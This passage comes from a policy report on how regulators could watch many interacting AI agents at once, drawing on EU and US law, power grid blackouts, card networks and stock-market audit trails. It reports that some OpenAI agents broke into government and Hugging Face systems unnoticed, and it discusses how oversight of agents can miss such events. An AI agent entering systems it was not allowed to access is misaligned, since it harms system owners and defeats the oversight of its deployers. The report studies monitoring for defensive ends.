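One bank's register might show that the bank rents computing from Amazon, and all the registers together show how many banks would be in trouble at once if Amazon's service failed. The EU's financial supervisory authorities use this information to designate critical suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

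A lead overseer can then inspect a critical supplier, request information from it and recommend changes. The overseer can penalise a supplier that withholds information, but cannot force one to follow a recommendation. The supplier is still under pressure to comply, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, order the financial firms it serves to stop using it.

DORA therefore closes a monitoring gap by pooling records that each firm already holds, and supervisors do not have to suspect anyone first. If enough banks came to depend on one AI model provider, that provider could become a critical supplier too. But supervisors would check whether its service was secure and could survive a failure. Even if every supplier's service ran perfectly, forty banks' agents could still push one another into bad decisions.

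### American promises and one state law

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments at the White House. Each company is to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The document leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

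The promised controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and giving staff enough authority to stop the model from hacking into other systems. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing them. If OpenAI had kept such a promise in July, it would probably have caught its agents sooner. But each company promised to watch only its own models and owes nothing to bystanders.

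*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports either. It describes two cases from earlier in the year that show why this matters. OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

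Federal legislation looks unlikely soon, because Duball reports that President Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government's vetting of new models before release is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework for it. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in areas such as security and identity. These standards could make agents easier to trace, but companies would not have to follow them.

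California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

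SB 53 also requires a channel for the public to report such incidents. This is useful because the person who sees the harm often isn't the one running the agent. But the Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified as an incident, since it injured nobody, and overpriced goods certainly would not.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Nugteren notes that it recognises system-wide risks, where one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. The framework recommends that organisations limit what their agents can do, make particular people accountable for them and monitor them after launch. It is voluntary and advises organisations only on their own deployments, so many companies could follow it fully without anyone having to compare their results.

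The UK has mostly relied on existing regulators, such as those for finance, competition and data protection, to apply their own laws to AI. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz mention "the lack of regulation in the UK" in passing. The UK does have a financial regime similar to DORA, under which the Treasury can designate critical suppliers for regulators to oversee. Like DORA, it focuses on the resilience of those suppliers' services.

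### Forty retailers and a price spiral

A made-up case shows the limits of these duties. Forty online retailers sell portable heaters, 15 of them in Germany, 15 in Britain and 10 in California. Each uses an AI agent that watches other sellers' prices and sets the retailer's own. Some agents add a markup to a rival's price, as bordeebook's software did. The agents never communicate, and every retailer is acting lawfully.

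Suppose the price of a heater doubles over three weeks in winter, a rise of about 3.4% a day. Each retailer sees its rivals' prices rising and its own pricing agent keeping up, as it would expect in a cold winter. The table shows who would have to report the price spiral to a public authority while it was happening.

| Party | Nearest duty | Must it report the spiral? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German retailers | AI Act duties as deployers, and as providers if they built their agents | No, because heater pricing is not high-risk |
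| British retailers | General competition and consumer law, plus the AI Act if their agents' output is used in the EU | No |
| Californian retailers | State and federal competition and consumer law; SB 53 covers model developers, not retailers | No |
| Companies that sold agents to the retailers | Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act | No, for the same reason as the German retailers |
| Model providers | Article 55 of the AI Act; SB 53 | No, unless it leads to a serious incident |
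| Online marketplace | EU rules for very large platforms | Not as it happens, though a yearly risk assessment might mention it |

Only the marketplace can see many of the agents' prices at once. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess each year how their services might harm society, including any negative effects on consumer protection. A careful platform might decide that these harms include runaway pricing by its sellers' agents. But it would assess only its own site, and might not finish until after the winter.

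For ordinary goods, then, nobody has a legal duty to look for the spiral or to report it if they notice it. The AI Act covers foreign companies when people use their systems' output in the EU, but it has no monitoring duty that fits these agents.

The law would require a little more if the German companies were selling life insurance, because their pricing agents would then be high-risk. From December 2027, the provider of each agent would have to analyse, where relevant, how that agent interacts with the others. Some providers might well notice that their agents were reacting to one another, but they would not have to tell anyone, because high premiums are probably not a serious incident.

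Suppose the product is heaters again, and someone who could not afford one dies of cold. A death can count as a serious incident even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. Article 73 still would not apply, because the agents are not high-risk, but the model providers might have to report under Article 55. If the retailers used models from three providers and all three reported, the AI Office would have evidence from more than one provider for the first time. But each provider would first have to connect the death with its own model, and it is hard to imagine how it would do so.

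### Do existing laws already cover the outcome?

The answer may lie outside AI law. If existing law already forbids the bad outcomes, it may not matter whether a person, a spreadsheet or a group of agents caused them. Nugteren wants the AI Act to do more about interacting agents, but she agrees that cartel-like collusion may fit better under competition law.

This is most convincing for intrusions. Breaking into a computer system without permission is generally illegal, and a group of lawyers has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-misuse law. Duball reports their argument that OpenAI is still liable even though its agents acted autonomously. The law does cover this kind of harm, but the case could still fail, since such laws often depend on what someone knew or intended, and OpenAI did not know of the intrusion.

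Competition law fits the price spiral less well. It bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, but the forty retailers made no agreement, and both EU and US law generally allow a company to watch its rivals' prices and respond on its own. EU consumer law requires sellers to tell consumers before they pay if automated decisions were used to personalise the price, but that disclosure doesn't stop the price from being high. The spiral might therefore hurt many customers without anyone breaking the law.

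Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that fears a lawsuit will take more care. The fear seems real, since Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it could face significant and unpredictable legal claims. Fear of liability gives a company a good reason to watch its own agents for intrusions, but it gives the heater retailers almost no reason to study the market as a whole, because none of them expects to be liable for it.

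The best argument for existing law is that competition authorities can investigate a market without accusing anyone. The European Commission may open an inquiry into a sector when signs such as rigid prices suggest that something is distorting competition, and it can require companies to answer questions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also impose remedies after an investigation, even if no company has broken the law, and Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. Either authority could demand the pricing instructions of every retailer in its market and find the problem, much as Michael Eisen did with the two booksellers.

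An authority may use these powers, but nobody has a duty to watch for the first signs. An authority has to notice the prices or receive a complaint, and then decide that heaters deserve its attention. A full British market investigation can take 18 months and may be extended by another six. That might be acceptable for prices that stay moderately high for years, as they could if the results of Fish and colleagues carry over to real markets. But it would be far too slow for the heaters or the textbook.

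## How do grid operators watch power stations they do not own?

Electricity grid operators cannot wait 18 months for a market investigation. Power stations must produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because the grid stores almost none. Current also spreads over every available path, so when one company's line fails, the power it carried moves onto other companies' lines almost at once. Hundreds of companies own parts of the North American grid, but it behaves like a single machine. The grid therefore needs an integrator, a body that keeps a shared system working when others own and run its parts.

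### Who does what

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the technical rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and Canadian authorities adopt them separately.

Under these rules, generator operators run the power stations. A balancing authority matches supply to demand within one area by having power stations raise or lower their output. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region, often containing many balancing areas, for problems that could spread. When the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), North America had 18 reliability coordinators and about 140 balancing areas, then called control areas. A coordinator may run an electricity market but may not trade in it, and many coordinators own no power lines.

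Control centres exchange instrument readings from power stations and substations every few seconds, so the coordinator can see conditions across a wide area. A program called a state estimator fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network to estimate values that nobody measured. A second program then removes one line or power station at a time from the model to check that the grid meets the N-1 criterion, which requires it to be able to survive the loss of any single element at all times. After a loss, the rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one.

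Coordinators also decide what data they need. Under NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Data and Information Specification and Collection*, each one keeps a written specification of that data, which applies to balancing authorities, local distribution companies, and the owners and operators of power stations and transmission lines. A coordinator can require data without first suspecting anyone, whereas the EU's AI Office must have a suspicion before it opens an investigation. FERC is extending the duty to supply data to another category of generator owners and operators, mostly those with smaller solar, wind and battery sites.

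A coordinator that sees a problem must act on it or order someone else to. It can instruct a power station to change its output or, as a last resort, a utility to cut off customers (load shedding). NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) allows a company to refuse only if it physically can't comply, or if complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, so a company can't refuse just because it would lose money. A company that can't comply must tell the coordinator as soon as it realises this.

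The duty to obey applies at all times, not just in emergencies. The drafting notes in an earlier version of the standard, NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2014), explain that a routine decision about whether to keep a line in service can matter too. The coordinator can also break the rules by failing to act. NERC grades both that failure and a company's unjustified refusal as severe, with no milder category for either.

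If two coordinators disagree about whether there is an emergency, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires the one that sees an emergency to write a plan and the others affected to carry it out, with similar exceptions for safety and the law. This will sometimes lead to unnecessary precautions, but it prevents disputes from delaying necessary ones.

### Dividing up a shared problem

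Every balancing authority on an interconnected grid measures the same frequency, because the generators turn in step, at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. An authority can therefore tell from the frequency that there is a shortage somewhere on the grid, but not whose shortage it is.

To work that out, each balancing authority calculates its area control error (ACE). In its basic form, without corrections for things like metering errors, the formula is:

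ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the power flowing out of the area minus the power flowing in. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz. It represents how much extra power the area should contribute when the frequency drops. The factor of 10 converts B to MW per hertz.

Suppose an area is exporting 520 MW against a schedule of 500 MW, the frequency is 59.98 Hz, and B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz:

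ACE = (520 − 500) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) = 20 − 10 = 10 MW

The area is sending out 20 MW more than planned. At this frequency it has to give its neighbours 10 MW of help, so the other 10 MW is its own surplus. It should lower its output by 10 MW, even though the grid as a whole is short of power.

That looks perverse until the other areas come in. Suppose the grid has three areas with the same frequency bias, and Area C has just lost a small power station:

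| Area | Exports above schedule | Help owed at 59.98 Hz | ACE | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | Lower output by 10 MW |
| B | 10 MW | 10 MW | 0 MW | None |
| C | −30 MW | 10 MW | −40 MW | Raise output by 40 MW |

The three errors add up to −30 MW, which is the shortage across the whole grid. The interchange terms cancel because one area's extra exports are another's extra imports. Once A and C make their corrections, the frequency returns to 60 Hz and every area is back on schedule.

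Each area needed the shared frequency, meters on its own borders, an agreed schedule and an agreed frequency bias, but it did not have to inspect another area's power stations. AI agents may well have no equivalent of these inputs. Area control error (ACE) also only detects an imbalance between supply and demand. A line can overheat, or the voltage in one city can drop, while the frequency stays close to normal.

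### Ohio, August 2003

This is roughly what happened on 14 August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy was the balancing authority. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), but a different coordinator, PJM, covered American Electric Power (AEP), the utility just to the south.

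MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 because its model showed a failed line as still in service. An analyst fixed the model, but he had switched off the automatic runs to work on it and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again, this time because a line was out in PJM's territory and its status did not feed into MISO's model automatically. MISO didn't call PJM to check until about 15:30, and its tools returned to full automatic operation only at 16:04.

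FirstEnergy's alarm software froze at about 14:14. The system had no alarm to tell the control room that the software had failed. The company's computer staff received automatic messages when the servers failed but did not tell the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Then three major lines failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each failure shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

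FirstEnergy's computers were still sending accurate readings to MISO, PJM and AEP. MISO's screens showed that circuit breakers had opened, but its software didn't show that this meant a line had been lost. MISO learned of the first failure only when it went through the log that evening. AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief fault on a line the two companies shared, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and saw no problem, and AEP then dismissed its own equipment's reading as a fluke. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to arrange relief for the same line, not knowing that another FirstEnergy line had failed three minutes earlier. The relief would have made little difference. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff thought the trouble was on AEP's system.

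At 16:05:57 a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected under the strain, and within minutes the failures spread across the Northeast in a blackout that cut off 61,800 MW. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting off 500 to 1,000 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

MISO's authority was also weak, so better software might not have been enough. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO power over its members, although the Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and PJM also had no joint procedure for when one spotted a problem in the other's area.

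The grid's frequency was not a useful warning sign. FirstEnergy lost its area control error (ACE) calculation for part of the afternoon, and the investigators found no evidence that this caused harm.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules

The industry had founded NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and its rules were voluntary. NERC counted seven violations by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM in the 2003 blackout, but could not fine anyone. Its members also voted on the rules, some of which were vague, and it had no standard for keeping trees away from lines.

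The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to NERC, FERC certified it as the official standards body on 20 July 2006. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. NERC still drafts the standards with the industry, but FERC can send them back.

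The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day and has since risen above $1.5 million with inflation adjustments. Regulators do use these powers; for example, Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout.

Coordinators are audited too, at least every three years, by NERC or one of its regional partner organisations. NERC's *Reliability Standard IRO-002-6*, which covers coordinators' monitoring systems, makes the same bodies responsible for enforcing it. FERC oversees NERC.

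The regional councils that made up NERC's membership used to fund it, and the Task Force wanted funding that did not depend on the companies NERC oversees. FERC now approves NERC's budget, and electricity suppliers pay in proportion to how much electricity their customers use. Coordinators such as MISO and PJM charge the users of their grids. Most of the cost ends up on electricity bills. Some of the fines may end up there too, because a non-profit coordinator has no shareholders to absorb them. Fines are therefore probably less of a deterrent for a coordinator than for a utility.

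The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved rules. Operators who expect to be sued for deliberately cutting off a few customers may wait too long to prevent a much larger blackout.

North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of the one in 2003. This is only weak evidence that the mandatory rules worked, because such blackouts were already rare and control rooms now have better software.

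### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had modern instruments and full legal authority. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. Two people from operators unaffected by the blackout led the panel.

The grid had apparently passed its official checks. In a statement on the panel's findings, Red Eléctrica (2026) says every prior analysis showed the system meeting all the security criteria. The company is defending itself, and it goes beyond the panel's report when it concludes that no cause was attributable to it, since the report expressly declined to assign responsibility. But its claim about the criteria is plausible because much the same was true in Ohio, where the grid could have survived any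 one of more than 800 possible failures just before the first of FirstEnergy's three lines failed.

This time, the voltage was too high. Operators manage voltage through reactive power, a component of alternating current. Equipment can supply reactive power, which raises the voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many of Spain's renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when they cut their output shortly after 12:32, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage for the rest. As with the two booksellers' pricing rules, each plant's response made sense on its own but helped trigger the next.

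According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, the first large disconnection came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. That gave Red Eléctrica 22 seconds, compared with the hour FirstEnergy and MISO had between the first line failure and the cascade.

The operator could not see some of what went wrong. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes rooftop solar systems, each too small for anyone to monitor, that switched off as the voltage rose. On the transmission grid, this appeared as an increase in demand, part of a rise of roughly 317 MW. Some larger plants disconnected too early because their protection settings differed from the requirements. Watching a plant's output would not reveal such a setting, because it has no effect until the voltage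 gets high enough.

Other weaknesses were visible, but the rules did little to correct them. Several large conventional power stations missed their voltage control targets and faced no financial consequence. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some plants were only required to stay connected up to that voltage, which left no margin.

Red Eléctrica also had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, which could have helped, but at 12:32 about 42% of their capacity was not connected. Staff had to switch them by hand, and there wasn't time. The automatic defences were fast enough, but engineers had designed them mainly for low frequency. They cut off customers as intended, which does not lower a high voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

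Even the official scale for classifying grid incidents recorded no high-voltage violation in Spain, although it did record a blackout there. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage stayed more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds before it collapsed, according to the Expert Panel's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026).

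The investigators could not fully reconstruct the event either. According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026), some plant owners had no recordings of the faults that disconnected their plants, so the panel could not establish why those plants tripped. Some clocks also differed by enough to make the order of events unclear. The Task Force had recommended time-synchronised recorders in 2004.

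The panel recommends reactors that switch automatically, tests of protection settings, and a permanent arrangement for sharing data, so that the next investigation doesn't have to wait for lawyers to negotiate access. But Power Magazine notes that these recommendations are voluntary and that the panel's mandate doesn't include checking whether anyone follows them.

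## How do payment networks and stock markets police their members?

Visa can enforce what it asks for, unlike the panel on the Iberian blackout. It can charge a bank whose merchants attract too much fraud, and can eventually expel the bank from the network. Visa has this power because the banks agreed to it by contract, not because it owns them or because a statute grants it.

### How a card payment works

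Suppose someone buys a $100 coat online by card. The payment involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer.

1. The merchant sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, usually through a payment processor.
2. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which forwards it to the issuing bank.
3. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. The answer returns by the same route within seconds.
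4. Later, often the next day, the network calculates what the banks owe one another. The issuing bank pays the acquirer, which pays the merchant, and each company keeps its fee.

If the coat never arrives, the cardholder can complain to the issuing bank, which can dispute the payment through the network. If the merchant loses the dispute, the acquirer takes back the $100 from the merchant. If the merchant has gone bankrupt by then, the acquirer usually bears the loss, so it has a reason to watch its merchants even if the network's rules don't require it.

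Each bank sees only its own customers' payments, but the network can see the amount, time, merchant and both banks for every payment it carries. A standard payment message doesn't list what the customer bought.

Card networks are a long-established case of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. A bank needs a licence to join and must follow the network's rulebook. An acquirer must vet its merchants and write the network's requirements into their contracts. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped for reasons such as fraud. Acquirers must check the list before they sign up a new merchant, and an entry stays on it for five years. This makes it hard for a merchant dropped by one acquirer to sign up with another.

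### Visa's fraud and dispute limits

In 2025 Visa merged its separate schemes for fraud and disputes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Each month Visa calculates a ratio for every acquirer and merchant, using only payments where the merchant didn't handle a physical card, which are mostly online. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) gives the formula:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

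The limits below apply in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, and only to companies with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The fee amounts come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page by the payment processor Checkout.com.

| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
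| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, for merchants whose own ratio is at least 0.5% |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more (2.2% before April 2026) | $8 |

Suppose an online shop settles 120,000 payments in a month. Criminals made 700 of them with stolen cards, and honest customers dispute another 520. A stolen-card payment can count twice, once when the issuing bank reports the fraud and again when it disputes the payment. If all 700 count twice, the total is 700 + 700 + 520 = 1,920, and the ratio is:

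1,920 ÷ 120,000 = 1.6%

The shop is over the limit, although only about 1% of its payments went wrong. Visa normally waives the charge the first time a company goes over the limit in any 12 months. After that, a month like this would cost 1,920 × $8 = $15,360.

Visa applies the merchant limit only if the acquirer is within its own limits, which cover all its merchants together. An acquirer can therefore have a few bad merchants but not many. Verifi, which Visa owns, says in *Introducing VAMP* that the acquirer is accountable if one of its merchants takes on too much risk. Visa can make a relatively small number of acquiring banks investigate millions of merchants, so it doesn't have to do so itself.

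The programme also covers enumeration, in which criminals guess card numbers by trying many combinations. A merchant reaches Visa's limit when it has 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of its payment requests. A bank might notice only a few odd requests for its own cards, while Visa can look for the pattern across all requests. This population-scale monitoring works because every attempt passes through the same network.

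The fraud and dispute ratio is much less useful for harms that customers don't notice. The forty heater retailers would not exceed Visa's limits just by raising prices, because customers who overpay for a heater still receive one. A criminal could also stay below the minimum count for merchants by running twenty shops that each produce 1,000 fraud reports and disputes a month. The acquirer's overall ratio might reveal the problem, but probably not if the shops used several acquirers.

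### What the networks learn about AI agents

In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes for purchases by AI agents. The schemes build on tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. In Mastercard's Agent Pay, the cardholder authorises a particular agent and can limit what it may spend. The agent pays with a token that identifies it to the banks, and a thief who steals the token can't use it freely elsewhere.

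A merchant also needs to know whether an agent visiting its website is genuine. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent attaches a digital signature to its requests. The merchant checks the signature against a key that Visa publishes. The signed message also shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, so the merchant can admit it without opening the site to every automated visitor.

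Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, focuses on proving what the user wanted. Someone who wants an agent to buy running shoes for under $120 while they sleep first signs a record of those conditions, called an intent mandate. A user who is present at the purchase also signs a second record with the exact shoes and price. A third record can show the network and the issuing bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. If the agent buys $300 boots, these records should help show whether the user, the agent or the merchant made the mistake.

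With such schemes, a network can learn that a recognised agent paid a particular merchant, how much it paid, and on whose authority. That might be enough for the network to notice thousands of agents from one developer suddenly sending money to the same new shop.

But the payment comes at the end of an interaction, and the network receives little information about what happened before it. If the participants in Project Deal had paid by card, a network could have recorded $38 for the broken bike, but not the offers that led to that price, the deals that fell through, or that a weaker model was selling. Even the heater spiral would be hard to spot, because the network would receive order totals without item prices.

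The payment network has no record of interactions that don't involve a payment. OpenAI's agents, for example, didn't buy anything from Hugging Face. Agents can also exchange data, pass on malicious instructions or settle on a shared convention without paying each other. An agent that doesn't enrol can still pay with an ordinary card number. Enrolment helps honest agents get past merchants' filters, but a deployer that wants to stay hidden gains nothing from it.

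### The crash that took 147 days to reconstruct

Americans can trade the same share on many competing exchanges and private venues, so no marketplace receives all the orders. This became a serious problem during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their joint report on the crash on 30 September, 147 days later.

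According to that report, US markets were already falling when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

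Share trading then broke down in a different way. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices looked abnormal, a sensible precaution for a firm that fears its data is wrong. But so many paused that some shares had almost no buyers left, much as Spain's power plants worsened the blackout by protecting themselves. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' recent values, some at a penny and others at $100,000 a share.

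The official report's reconstruction was also incomplete. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with manipulating the same futures contract that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. He had used spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

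American regulators had plenty of data in 2010, but it was scattered. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the older sources as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. The regulators' main system for requesting records from brokers covered only completed trades, so it couldn't reveal spoofing, which relies on orders the trader cancels.

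### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of orders, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the 2010 flash crash.

Brokers and exchanges report each order to a database when a customer places it, and again whenever someone sends it to another firm, changes it, cancels it or carries it out. Each report carries an identifier, which the database uses to link the reports into a single history. If a broker sends a customer's order to Nasdaq, where there is no seller, and the order then moves to the New York Stock Exchange, a regulator can follow it the whole way, even though each exchange has only its own part of the record.

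The database also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers, which helps with a problem much like the one AI deployers face. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader, and brokers look out for customers who should have registered but didn't. If a customer splits $30 million evenly between three brokers, each sees only $10 million. According to the SEC, the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that a broker can't know about trading elsewhere and suggested that the SEC find unregistered large traders itself by adding up the trades under each code.

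The data arrives too slowly to stop a crash like the one in 2010, which lasted minutes. Firms report by 8 a.m. the day after a trade. Regulators get the raw data a day later, and the corrected, linked version six days after the trade. The data would still have saved investigators of the 2010 crash a great deal of time.

The CAT would not have given investigators all the data, because it covers shares and options but not futures. The fund's sales and Sarao's spoofing both took place in the futures market, so investigators would still have had to combine two regulators' data.

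The system has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run and to process about 14.6 trillion records. It handled 154 trillion events in 2024, and the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After the exchanges and the SEC cut some requirements, including how long the database must keep records, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

Privacy objections have also changed the system. The original plan would have stored customers' social security numbers, names and addresses. Brokers now convert each social security number into an interim code, and a separate part of the system turns that into the customer's final code. In January 2026 the SEC permanently dropped the requirement to collect names and addresses. Regulators have to ask the broker which customer a code belongs to.

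Critics still object to the government recording so much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, told the SEC that its earlier collection of personal data violated the constitutional right to privacy. The worry about abuse is reasonable, and the SEC itself has asked how to stop a bad actor inside the agency from targeting people out of political hostility. Removing names reduces this danger but doesn't eliminate it, because someone with access could still follow one person's trades and find the name elsewhere.

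### Who pays, and who decides

A dispute over funding threatened the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA controlled its budget, but the SEC's 2023 funding plan let them pass all their costs on to brokers. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) explains that the court objected partly because the exchanges could pass on the whole cost while keeping control. The court suspended its ruling for 60 days to give the SEC time.

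In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes a three-way split of the fees for each trade among the exchange or self-regulator, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities went back to court within days.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail database and paying for it with money from Congress. The proposal would also cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data, but directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.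 The existing system continues until the SEC adopts a final rule.

Nasdaq, FINRA, Citadel and several other companies and industry groups had already told the SEC that they favoured public funding, which would relieve them of the cost. It would also end the arrangement in which one group sets the budget and another pays. But Congress could underfund the system, which it can't easily do to NERC, whose funding comes from electricity suppliers.

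The proposal also covers clocks, which caused trouble for the investigators in Spain. Most firms would have to keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. A fast trading program can place and cancel many orders in that time, so the sequence of events at two firms could still be unclear.

### Stopping a market without knowing why it is falling

A market-wide circuit breaker can act much faster than the CAT because it needs little information. In the United States, it compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, all stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. The first two limits don't apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close.

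The SEC approved these limits after the Flash Crash, when the older circuit breaker did not trigger because the market fell less than the required 10%. Regulators also limited how far a single stock's price can move within a few minutes, which deals more directly with trades at a penny.

The 7% limit stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Prices often kept falling afterwards, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed down 12%. But a pause still gives people time to check their systems, find money and decide whether they still want to sell. The market did not reach the 13% limit on any of the four days, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breaker had worked as intended.

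China had a much worse experience with its circuit breaker. The rule took effect at the start of 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

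The two limits were too close together. After the first pause, an investor who wanted to sell knew that another small drop would shut the market until the next day, which was a good reason to sell at once. On 7 January the index went from the first limit to the second within a few minutes of trading. The Chinese regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it withdrew the rule.

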